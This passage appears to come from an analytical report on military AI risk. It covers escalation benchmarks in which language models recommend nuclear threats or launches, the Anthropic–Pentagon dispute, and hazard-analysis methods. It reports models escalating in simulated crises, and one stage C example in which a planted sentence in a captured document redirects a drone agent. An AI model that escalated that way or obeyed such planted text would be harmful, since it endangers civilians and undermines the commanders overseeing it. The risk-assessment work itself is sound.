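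*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a project of CSIS and the company Scale AI, is the most recent large test. Experts wrote 76 scenarios about escalation and 75 about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Eight models each answered 9,514 versions of the questions five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

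Nuclear use made up less than 2 percent of the escalation answers from each of the eight models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose not to escalate more often than any other model (58 percent) but also chose nuclear use most often (1.9 percent), so an average would again hide the rare, severe answers.

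GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 experiments:

| Experiment | GPT-5.2's task | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | Lead a nuclear power through a whole crisis | Games in which it used nuclear weapons | 64% |
| Touchent | Advise the only nuclear power on one move, with orders to win | Runs in which it launched | 93–100% |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses to a crisis | Answers that recommended nuclear use | Under 2% |

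Part of the gap comes from counting games rather than decisions. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If a model chose nuclear use in 2 percent of its decisions, and the decisions were independent, it would do so at least once in 28 percent of 16-turn games. That is still far below 64 percent, so differences in the rules and situations probably account for much of the rest. An assessor could not treat any of the three figures as GPT-5.2's rate in other settings. Suppliers have also moved on to newer models, such as the GPT-6.2 Astra in Gray Swan's cheating tests.

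### Rules, prompts and stakes

The rules of a game can push players towards escalation. In Payne's game, the side that chose the more forceful action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and enough territory won the game. Conceding usually lost territory. The models' refusal to concede may therefore be due as much to the scoring as to the models themselves. Touchent deliberately made launching the winning move, to see which models would hold back anyway.

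The referee also affects how a simulated crisis unfolds. In the experiment by Rivera and colleagues, GPT-3.5 filled this role and wrote the consequences of every turn, whichever model was playing. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, calls one of the resulting problems "escalation-through-adjudication". If the referee describes an ambiguous move as hostile, the players respond to hostility that none of them chose.

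Small changes in a prompt can also have large effects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of Touchent's English runs and none of the Japanese ones when its side was already winning. Adding an instruction to reason only in English raised the English rate to 93 percent. With the same English prompt and an instruction to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37 percent. Five other models launched in most runs regardless of the language.

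Jensen and colleagues found that the models' recommendations depended more on which country they were advising than on how threatening the scenario's wording was. Averaged over the eight models, nuclear threats or use made up 31 percent of the recommendations to North Korea and 10 percent of those to the United States in otherwise identical scenarios. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the share by at most 8 percentage points. The differences between countries are not necessarily errors, because real nuclear doctrines differ.

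Models often gave different advice when asked the same question again. Each escalation question was asked five times, with the options in varying order, and all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the questions. For 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This inconsistency is a problem for an army whatever the true rate of escalation, because two officers could ask the same model the same question and get opposite advice.

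None of these games has real stakes. Payne suggests that fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis and that models may lack it. But experts in a wargame also know that nobody will die, so comparing them with models does not show how frightened leaders would behave. Telling a model that it is playing a game may also affect its choices. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models refused to answer direct questions about a nuclear strike. This design kept refusals, which are a kind of restraint, out of the results.

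### Leaders, advisers and the missing comparison

In most plausible military uses, a model would advise people, not lead a country. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. An official can ignore bad advice. If a model recommended a nuclear threat in 20 percent of crises, which is within the range the benchmark found, and officials accepted one in 50 of those recommendations, its advice would lead to a threat in 0.4 percent of crises. The one in 50 is invented, because none of these experiments measured how often officials follow such advice.

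The Carnegie Endowment (2024) argues that AI advice could reduce groupthink in a crisis by widening the range of options, but could also encourage it. Rivera and colleagues consider advice safer than autonomous action, but warn that officials may come to act on it with little thought, which would in effect hand their decisions to the model. The earlier experiments on automation bias measured reliance on advice about aircraft pictures, so their figures are weak evidence of how much a cabinet would rely on AI advice.

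Touchent's models were called advisers, but most still readily recommended a launch, and the experiment counted each recommendation as a launch. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a game that did include people. Fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives faced a Russia run by ChatGPT in a crisis near Svalbard, in the Arctic. But the model was their opponent, so the game could not measure what happens when officials take a model's advice.

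Testing the original conjecture, that AI makes a crisis *more* violent, requires a comparison with the same crisis without AI. Among these experiments, only the one by Lamparth and colleagues included such a comparison. Its results were mixed, and the models it used are now obsolete. Lamparth and colleagues also cite earlier American efforts to replace human players with computer models, which led to more "rational" play and more nuclear use. That finding predates language models and might not apply to them.

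Real conflicts can't clearly show how AI affects escalation. According to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), AI has played a part in operations in Iran, Ukraine, Gaza and Venezuela, but nobody can rerun those conflicts without it, and each had many other causes of violence. Evidence of how humans behave in nuclear crises is also limited. Payne points out that in about 80 years of nuclear weapons, none has been used in a crisis between great powers, which could reflect a strong taboo or good luck.

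### A type of risk without a rate

Sceptics doubt that better models would solve these problems. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, argues that even a model that could mirror human decisions in a wargame would not capture how strange people are. This is a good reason not to use simulated leaders to forecast what real ones will do, but it is a weaker objection to experiments that test how the models themselves behave, because armed forces may use those models in real headquarters.

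A simulation can reveal a type of risk without measuring how often it occurs. A single game in which a deadline makes a restrained model aggressive shows that this can happen. Assessors can then look for deadlines in the intended use and test the actual system with and without them. Matlin similarly argues that wargames can expose failures as stress tests but do not show that a system is safe enough for consequential use.

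The absence of escalation is weaker evidence than its presence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never launched in 30 Japanese runs when its side was winning, but a model with a true launch rate of nearly 10 percent would have a 5 percent chance of producing that result. The runs also covered only one scenario.

Escalation is also hard to call a single risk type because it may have several causes. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran another game with AI players, between two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute, and say they do not know where AI escalation comes from. Rivera and colleagues suggest that models may have learned from a literature on international relations that pays more attention to escalation than to de-escalation. Other possible causes include the scoring rules, the referee and orders to win. A headquarters could change the orders within a day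 if they are the cause, but a different prompt may not be a lasting remedy if the cause is in the training.

### What an assessor could write down

Suppose the headquarters in the illustration starts asking its stage B language model how to respond to incidents on the border. An entry for this new use might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk type | Advice from a language model leads commanders to answer an incident with more force than they would have used without it. The cause is uncertain, and there may be several. |
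| How it could happen | A deadline, an order to win or the wording of a question changes the advice, and staff act on a single answer. |
| Severity | Up to war between states, including nuclear war if either side has nuclear weapons. |
| Probability | No basis for an estimate. |
| Evidence | Models from several suppliers escalated in simulations from 2024 to 2026. Results from the one comparison with experts were mixed. None of the experiments measured the effect of advice on officials. |

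The probability field should stay blank for now, even though the experiments report many percentages that could go in it. Sisson finds no widely accepted method for estimating the probability of any category of AI-powered military crisis. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese participant in the same US–China dialogue, agrees in a published comment on Sisson's paper, saying there is too little data on real failures of military AI. An experiment in which officials face the same crises with and without the model's advice would provide a useful first number. It would measure how much the advice changes their decisions in an exercise, but not how often the headquarters will face such a crisis.

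## Why military rules lag behind new risks

People are obliged to act on a risk listed in a register only if a rule requires it, and military rules change slowly. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and didn't replace it until January 2023. By contrast, staff using GenAI.mil built 100,000 agents within months of the portal's opening. Military rules lag for at least six reasons: timing, definitions, legal exemptions, secrecy, rivalry between states, and dependence on private suppliers.

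### Easy to change early, expensive to change late

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the timing problem now called Collingridge's dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, other things depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his cases, leaded petrol, car makers had designed engines around the fuel and oil companies had designed refineries to make it, so removing the lead meant changing both.

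Careful planning makes the dilemma no easier to escape when officials lack data, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a log of everything the stage C agent looked at would cost $1 million to build before the army fields the tool, and $20 million to add once 100 headquarters use it. Building the log early saves money on average if the chance of needing it is above 5 percent. But before the tool is in use, officials have no records they could use to judge whether the chance is that high.

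A supplier can replace an AI model overnight, but the arrangements around the model are harder to replace. If 20 people using Maven can do the work of a targeting cell that once had more than 2,000, an army that cuts its cell to that size and then loses confidence in the software cannot quickly rebuild the larger one.

The Pentagon's removal of Claude gives a rough idea of how hard it is to change course. The Pentagon decided in February 2026 to drop Anthropic's products and planned to finish by the end of August. It missed that date because Claude was part of so many systems, according to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean summary of a BBC report from 5 October. On 11 September, Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, still described a fast-tracked migration. The president and the defence secretary had both ordered this change,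 so one that only a safety office wanted would probably take longer.

Collingridge had little faith in better forecasting. He advised decision-makers to prefer options that are easy to correct if they turn out badly. On that view, the army should pay for the log even though nobody can yet estimate the probability, because the log would make later mistakes easier to find.

### A definition built around the weapon

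The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sorts weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning a person can stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.

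The directive does not cover unarmed drones, mines, autonomous cyber tools, or any system that is not a weapon system. An AI agent that broke into an enemy's network would therefore not be covered, however autonomous it was.

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, argues that the categories are usable but have unclear boundaries. One problem is how narrowly a "specific target group" must be defined. The directive gives a particular formation of enemy tanks as an example and rules out a general class, such as one model of tank. In the article's hypothetical case, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt the tanks one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the commander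 selected.

Another problem is that a weapon's class depends on orders as well as engineering. The American defence company Anduril makes Altius drones that can find and track targets by themselves, and markets them as supervised by an operator. Its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each attack. Just Security points out that forces may therefore use what could be an autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. A commander could then move the drone into the autonomous class by changing a procedure, with no new code for testers to examine.

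The most important gap for newer systems concerns AI agents. The company Scale AI uses the term "agentic warfare" for AI that plans and carries out actions over several steps, and Just Security finds it unclear where this would fall under the directive. The autonomy may lie in a network of systems rather than in any single weapon.

The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system broadly, as weapons and the related equipment, services and people needed to use them. Lawyers could therefore argue either way about whether a recommendation tool is part of a weapon system.

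| Stage | If the tool is not part of a weapon system | If it is part of one |
|---|---|---|
| A: classifier | Outside the directive | Semi-autonomous. The directive's examples include identifying possible targets and pointing them out to operators. |
| B: language model | Outside the directive | Probably semi-autonomous, although the directive's example is ranking *selected* targets, and this model ranks them before anyone has selected one. |
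| C: agent | Outside the directive, like the unarmed drones it steers | Neither class fits well. |

Stage C is hard to classify under the directive, which defines target selection as identifying a target for engagement. The agent arguably does that when it drafts a strike order, so it is hard to say an operator selected the target. But the officer must still sign the order, so the system cannot attack without a person. The Pentagon would probably treat the signature as the selection. The tool's legal position would then be the same at all three stages, even though the risks grew at each one.

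The directive's narrow scope is reasonable for most office tools, because the law of war applies to every strike whatever software was involved, and a weapons policy that covered all 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil would swamp its reviewers. It is harder to defend for the stage C agent, because tools outside the directive's scope are exempt from its requirement that testers look for "unanticipated emergent behavior". The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, so these definitions may change.

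### The European exemption

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a company. According to its preamble, the Act excludes these systems because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states and because international law is the more suitable framework for military AI.

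Suppose a company adapts the stage A classifier to spot people crossing a border and sells it to a border police force. The Act classes such a system as high-risk, so the company must manage the system's risks throughout its life, ensure it keeps logs, design it so that people can oversee it, and report serious incidents to the authorities. If the company sells the same code to an army for battlefield use, the Act imposes none of these duties. A regulator should therefore learn of a new kind of failure in the police version, but if the army's version fails in the same way, the unit that notices may be the only one to know.

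The EU AI Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does apply when an army lends its tool to a rescue service after a flood. Companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU have separate duties under the Act, even if some of their customers are armies. An army may benefit indirectly from the resulting tests, although they were not designed to show how a model behaves in a military headquarters.

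The exemption is not necessarily a mistake. A civilian regulator may be a poor judge of weapons, and every member state can write equivalent rules for its own forces. But each state has to do so separately, and the Act sets no deadline.

### Failures that stay secret

Secrecy delays new rules by keeping the evidence for them scattered. Suppose ten armed forces use the same tool, each for 1,000 missions a year, and a hidden fault appears on average once in 5,000 missions. The chance that at least one force encounters the fault within the year is 86 percent, but for any particular force it is only 18 percent. If forces do not share their failures, most of them will go on using the tool without knowing about the fault.

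Even allies who are willing to share information about a fault can be too slow to prevent harm. In February 1991, during the first Gulf War, an American Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office, traces the failure to a rounding error in the system's clock that grew the longer the computer ran. After 100 hours the clock was off by about a third of a second, enough to make the radar look for the missile in the wrong place. Israeli forces had noticed the drift and sent data to the Americans two weeks before the attack. The Americans wrote a correction, but it reached Dhahran the day after the missile hit.

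That was a single arithmetical error in a system that both countries operated. A report that a classifier misses vehicles under wet netting would be harder to share, because an enemy who obtained it could learn how to hide. Forces therefore have a good reason to keep such reports secret. Sharing them only among allies would reduce the danger but leave every other user of the same model uninformed.

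Secrecy can also hide a failure from the people best placed to correct it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the monitoring of Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security users. The software gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores or directly observe how the Pentagon uses the model. This protects military operations, but Anthropic may not learn about a fault unless a user or a partner company such as Palantir reports it.

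### Why both sides field early

Rivalry can delay a rule even when every government agrees it would be sensible. Suppose two armies must each decide whether to field a new system now or wait a year for more testing. An army gains 4 points if only it has the system and loses 4 if only its rival does. If both have it, these effects cancel out. An army that fields the system early also loses 3 points through accidents and failures, whatever its rival does. The first number in each cell is the army's score and the second is its rival's.

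| | Rival waits | Rival fields early |
|---|---|---|
| Army waits | 0, 0 | −4, 1 |
| Army fields early | 1, −4 | −3, −3 |

If the rival waits, the army scores 1 by fielding early and 0 by waiting. If the rival fields early, the army scores −3 by fielding early and −4 by waiting. Fielding early is better in both cases, so both armies do it and each score −3, although both would prefer that neither did. The earlier game about fast and careful review of targets had the same structure.

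The two governments already know that they would both gain by waiting, so the payoffs have to change before either will wait. Suppose that being the only side with the system is worth just 2 points, perhaps because the rival can copy it within weeks. An army that fields early against a rival who waits now scores −1, so waiting is the better response. Fielding early is still the best response to a rival who does the same, so the result depends on what each side expects. If *p* is the chance that the rival fields early, waiting scores −4*p* on average and fielding early scores −1 − 2*p*. Waiting is better only when *p* is below one half. With these payoffs, treaties and inspections could help by making each side more confident that the other is waiting.

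If the loss from being second is also cut from 4 points to 2, for example by a good defence against the rival's system, waiting is the better choice whatever the rival does. Cutting that loss alone would not be enough, because each army would still be tempted to field the system if it expected the other to wait.

The remaining number is the cost of early failures. If it is 5 instead of 3, each army does better to wait whatever its rival does, even if the other payoffs keep their original values. But an assessment that counts only known hazards might put the cost at 3 when unlisted hazards would bring it to 5, and both armies would then rush because of the bad estimate.

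### The Pentagon's case for speed

In an AI strategy issued on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. Alignment means getting a model to act reliably as its developers and users intend. One of the strategy's subsection headings, cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, calls for "Hard-Nosed Realism" about responsible AI in place of "Utopian Idealism".

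There is a good case for adopting military AI without waiting. An army that waits still faces risks. Its soldiers continue to rely on slower intelligence and on human judgement, which can also lead them to kill the wrong people, as when the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Its rivals may not wait. The White House asserts that America's competitors are already using such systems with little regard for human oversight. If so, American caution would give less careful states the lead, and a lost war, unlike most software errors, cannot be corrected. An army may also learn very little by waiting, since tests rarely reveal hazards that nobody thought to test for. Troops discover many of these in use, so an army that starts early might end up with a safer system as well as a stronger one.

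The last step of the argument depends on what the software does. An army can correct a miscount of spare parts, but a strike on a neighbour's border guards might start a war, which is no easier to undo than losing one. The argument is therefore much stronger for fielding logistics tools early than for fielding the stage C agent early. An army could field the logistics tools first and learn a good deal from them before deciding whether to field the agent.

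Learning from use also requires someone to record failures and act on them. An army that fields systems quickly but monitors them poorly takes on the risk without learning from it.

A more basic difficulty is that the strategy assumes, in the game above, that falling behind is worse than early failures, and nobody has measured either harm. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe how uncertain officials tend to overestimate AI weapons, which is a reason to doubt that assumption. But the critics have no measurements either, so they cannot show that early failures would be worse.

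Because the strategy is public, its commitment to speed gives the rival and other states a reason to raise their estimate of *p*, and they may hurry in response. The policy would then partly cause the danger that justified it.

On balance, the argument is most convincing for defensive systems without which people would soon die, such as interceptors for a base under missile attack. It is weakest for systems that advise on how to respond in a crisis, where the worst outcome is a nuclear war and a few months' delay would do comparatively little harm.

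### Models that change on the supplier's schedule

An army decides when to change the guns it owns, but the supplier of a general-purpose model decides when to release a new version and when to stop supporting the old one. Hegseth's January strategy encourages frequent updates. An important criterion for new purchases is whether the Pentagon can deploy models within 30 days of their public release. If a supplier released a version every 60 days and a full military test took 90 days, every version would already have a successor by the time it was approved.

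The problem lies in new versions of a model and the effort of moving from one to the next, rather than in suppliers secretly altering a model already running on a classified network. In the California case, the Pentagon at first relied on the idea that Anthropic had "backdoor" access to its deployed models, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California records that both sides now agree it has none.

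Suppliers also limit military use of their AI through contracts. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for Pentagon work allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These terms in effect served as a rule on emerging risks before the government had written its own, although Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

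### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. The January strategy then required an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

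Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. The company also believed that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei said the company's limits on Claude's use reflected knowledge of how the models fail, and that he was not second-guessing how the Pentagon runs its operations. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

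The Pentagon held that the government decides how to use its tools within the law, and that a contractor should have no veto. Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that its concerns were "understandable" but that other suppliers had never raised them. A serious argument for the Pentagon's position is that a commander who plans an operation around a model needs to know that the supplier won't object halfway through, and that voters can't replace a company's management as they can a government. In court the government also repeatedly cited a 2025 incident in which the commercial version of Claude refused some of a federal health agency's prompts. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had intended this, and the company had worked to resolve it.

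At the same meeting Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government shut a company out of defence contracts, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and made a formal determination under a second statute on 3 March, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reports. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

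| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Statute behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Early ruling | 26 March: for Anthropic | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |

Judge Rita Lin in California had already criticised the Pentagon in a March ruling, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. Her August order held that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its remaining argument was that it could not trust the company. Lin doubted that officials really feared sabotage, because they had threatened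 to compel Anthropic to supply Claude days before they banned it and were still discussing work with its Mythos model. She accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers.

The appeals court gave more weight to the government's judgement. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work that the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic's lawyer had argued in May that the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying the product (Bloomberg, 2026, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). The two rulings concern different statutes, so Anthropic's victory in California did not lift the designation that the appeals court upheld.

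On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

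Neither case depended on whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous warfare, which is the question an assessor would ask. The dispute ended Anthropic's restriction at the Pentagon without replacing it with a standard based on measurement. "Any lawful use" leaves the limits to existing law, which is slow to cover new risks. But a company's contract is a poor substitute for law, because it covers only that company's models and a customer with other suppliers can refuse to sign it.

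The Pentagon has replaced Claude with other companies' models. Belfiore (2026), in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, reports that Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on American television that the change had not hampered operations. Sankar has an interest in saying so because Palantir is the contractor that runs Maven, and smooth operations are not evidence about error rates. A different model will make different mistakes, but a contract dispute determined the schedule for the change, not the time testers needed.

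### What NSPM-11 requires of suppliers

President Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026, while both cases were under way. Under the White House memorandum, national security agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable, degrade or block the use of an AI system that American forces depend on. They must also ensure that no company can materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

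Another clause tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies, including subcontractors, that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant waivers of up to one year where national security requires them, and must report each one to the White House within 30 days. Breaking Defense notes that a waiver could cover Claude Mythos, which the National Security Agency was using at the time.

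The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the termination clause as aimed at companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology, and says that most observers see it as a response to the Anthropic dispute. However, the clause's wording concerns a company's *capability* to prevent use, and Anthropic's limits were contractual promises that it had no technical means to enforce. The same section of the memo also calls for deep partnerships with industry and prompt access to the most advanced models, so an agency could argue that restrictive terms conflict with that section.

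The requirement to approve material changes is the most useful of these clauses for risk assessment, because the Pentagon could use it to insist on retesting before a new version goes into service. But the memorandum does not define a material change, and small updates can alter how a model behaves. The requirement can also delay safety fixes, because a supplier that finds a dangerous flaw in its model cannot correct the military's copy until an official agrees. If testers fall behind, that official will have to choose between keeping a version with a known flaw and accepting one that nobody has tested for military use.

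## Finding risks that nobody has listed

Retesting an updated model helps only if the testers know what to look for. Methods of searching for hazards differ mainly in how much the assessors must know at the start. A checklist covers only risks that someone has already named, while a red team can begin with little more than a working system and a goal.

### Lists of known risks

*AI and International Security* (Puscas, 2023), published by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), divides the risks of AI into two clusters of three. The risks of the technology are safety failures, attacks on the AI system, and problems in how people work with it. The risks to global security are miscalculation, escalation, and proliferation (the spread of weapons). Puscas interviewed seven experts and adapted the structure from a taxonomy of security risks to commercial space missions.

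Puscas acknowledges that the boundaries between categories are not always clear, and other authors divide the subject differently. The research organisation RAND used three headings in 2020: ethical and legal, operational, and strategic. A mistaken strike on an ambulance could fit under any of the three. A British taxonomy from 2023 sorts risks by when they arise, from design to long-term use.

The AI Risk Repository, a database hosted at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), compiles risks from existing lists. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues describe how they built it in *The AI Risk Repository* (2024). They searched for documents that classify AI risks, found 17,288 articles, used machine-learning software to decide when to stop screening them, and selected 43 documents. They later added 31 that experts recommended. The current version contains 1,725 risks from these 74 documents,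 sorted by cause (human or AI, intentional or not, before or after deployment) and by kind of harm (seven domains with 24 subdomains).

The average document in the repository covered 8 of the 24 subdomains, so an army that relied on one typical list would overlook two-thirds of them. Only 7 percent of the documents covered risks from interactions between AI systems, such as the copied cheating in Vaid's experiments. The repository excludes documents about a single sector, so it would leave out a list written only for military AI. It also doesn't record how likely or severe each risk is.

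Slattery and colleagues recommend using the subdomains as a checklist for design reviews. This takes little effort and stops assessors from forgetting what others have already learned. But the list grows only after someone else has described a risk. AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) reports just over 1,600 risks from 65 documents, and the increase since then came from adding nine more documents.

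Lists based on evidence of past harm have a similar limit. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) catalogues 37 risks from the accounts and credentials that AI agents use to reach other software. It supports the entries with evidence such as documented incidents and threat intelligence, which makes them credible but tends to exclude anything that has not happened yet.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026 by the audit office of the US Congress, describes a different kind of check at the Pentagon. In "policy sandboxes", officials compare AI use cases with existing policy to find gaps, risks and problems with safety or performance. A sandbox could plausibly show that the stage C agent fits neither class of weapon in Directive 3000.09. But officials can only compare the uses they know about. The Pentagon had reported 378 AI use cases by February 2026. One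 use case may cover many agents, but officials have probably not compared most of the agents on GenAI.mil with existing policy.

### From a hazard to the harm

Pathway modelling starts with a named hazard and traces how it could lead to harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) divides each path into a hazard, an event and a consequence. In its example about weapons of mass destruction, the hazard is a model with the relevant knowledge, the event is the release of a dangerous substance, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin counts the model's capability as the hazard even though it can also help medical research.

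A path for stage C of the illustration might look like this:

1. Hazard: the agent reads captured documents and can also steer drones.
2. Event: a sentence planted in one document makes the agent send a drone away from a road.
3. Consequence: enemy troops cross the road unseen and ambush a convoy.

From the path, the assessor can see more than one place to intervene. The army could stop the agent from steering drones based on enemy documents, or it could keep a second drone, which the agent does not control, over the road. An assessor working from a checklist entry labeled only "prompt injection" would probably think of only the first.

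An assessor who has never thought of planted sentences will not draw this path. Chin offers some help by describing risks along seven dimensions, including whether the harm is intentional, whether one AI system or several cause it, and whether it spreads to outsiders. Each dimension has two or three possible values, which makes 192 combinations. An assessor could check which combinations have no entry in the risk register. In the path above, replacing one agent with several would prompt the assessor to ask whether the planted sentence could spread from one headquarters to another through a shared log. Many of the combinations would probably contain no real risk, but checking them takes only time.

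Assessors can also start from what the system can affect. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, recommend this for preventing loss of control, because researchers still understand too little about which capabilities and tendencies of a model would cause it. Assessors list the system's "affordances", meaning the resources and opportunities that let it affect the world. For each one, they consider every action it could enable and what harm might follow, and then limit the system's permissions to those its task requires.

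One affordance of the stage C agent is control of the drones' cameras. An enemy who watches the drones could work out which villages interest the headquarters. A drone that keeps circling a neighbouring country's border post could look like preparation for an attack. Neither hazard involves a wrong target, so assessors who thought of the tool only as a source of recommendations might miss both.

Assessors cannot in practice consider every action a model could take, because affordances combine. Ten affordances make 45 pairs and 120 sets of three, and a capable model may use them in ways its assessors did not foresee.

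### Accidents in which nothing breaks

A simple pathway model works best when each event leads to the next. For cases with feedback loops or several small problems that combine, Chin recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed the method and described it in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). STPA treats safety as a control problem, so it can find hazards that arise even when every component works.

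NASA probably lost its Mars Polar Lander to such a hazard in December 1999. When the lander's legs unfolded during the descent, the jolt could make their sensors briefly signal a touchdown. Engineers knew about this effect, but the software requirements did not mention it. The software most likely stored the false signal and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The sensors had behaved as expected, and the software had met its written requirements.

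STPA has four steps, shown here for stage C:

1. Analysts define the losses they want to prevent, such as civilian deaths or an unintended attack on another country, and the conditions that lead to them. One such condition is a strike on a place where civilians are present.
2. They draw the control structure, which shows who gives commands to whom and what feedback comes back. The officer gives the agent tasks and signs or refuses its drafts. The agent steers the drones, receives their pictures, and chooses which ones to attach to a draft.
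3. They take each command and ask how it could be unsafe in four ways.
4. They work out causal scenarios, which explain why each unsafe command might happen. Common reasons include wrong beliefs, missing or late feedback, and conflicting goals.

One of the agent's commands is to point a drone's camera at a proposed target. The third step gives the following results:

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
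|---|---|
| The agent does not give it | The agent drafts a strike order from an old picture and sends no drone to look again. |
| The agent gives it, and this causes a hazard | The agent uses the only available drone and leaves a friendly patrol without cover. |
| The agent gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The drone looks at the target before the school next door opens, but the strike comes afterwards. |
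| The command ends too soon or lasts too long | The drone leaves before the officer has decided. |

The situation in the last row could plausibly cause an accident. Suppose the agent has instructions to use the drones efficiently. Once the classifier has confirmed an enemy truck in a farmyard, the agent sends the drone to the next detection. The officer has other drafts to read and signs the one for this truck nine minutes later. By then a family has walked into the yard, and the drone is no longer there to show them.

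The camera took a clear picture, the classifier labelled the truck correctly, the agent followed its instructions, and the officer read the draft carefully. An assessor who asked how each component could fail would have listed a dirty lens, a wrong label, an invented fact and a lost radio link, none of which occurred. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe the general problem with agents, which is that a series of authorised steps can produce an outcome that nobody approved.

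Analysts using STPA can also turn an unsafe command into a rule against it. The army could require the drone to stay until the officer decides and any strike is over, or it could make a draft expire when its latest picture is more than two minutes old. The first rule would leave fewer drones free for other tasks, while the second would send more drafts back to a busy officer, which may lower the quality of review.

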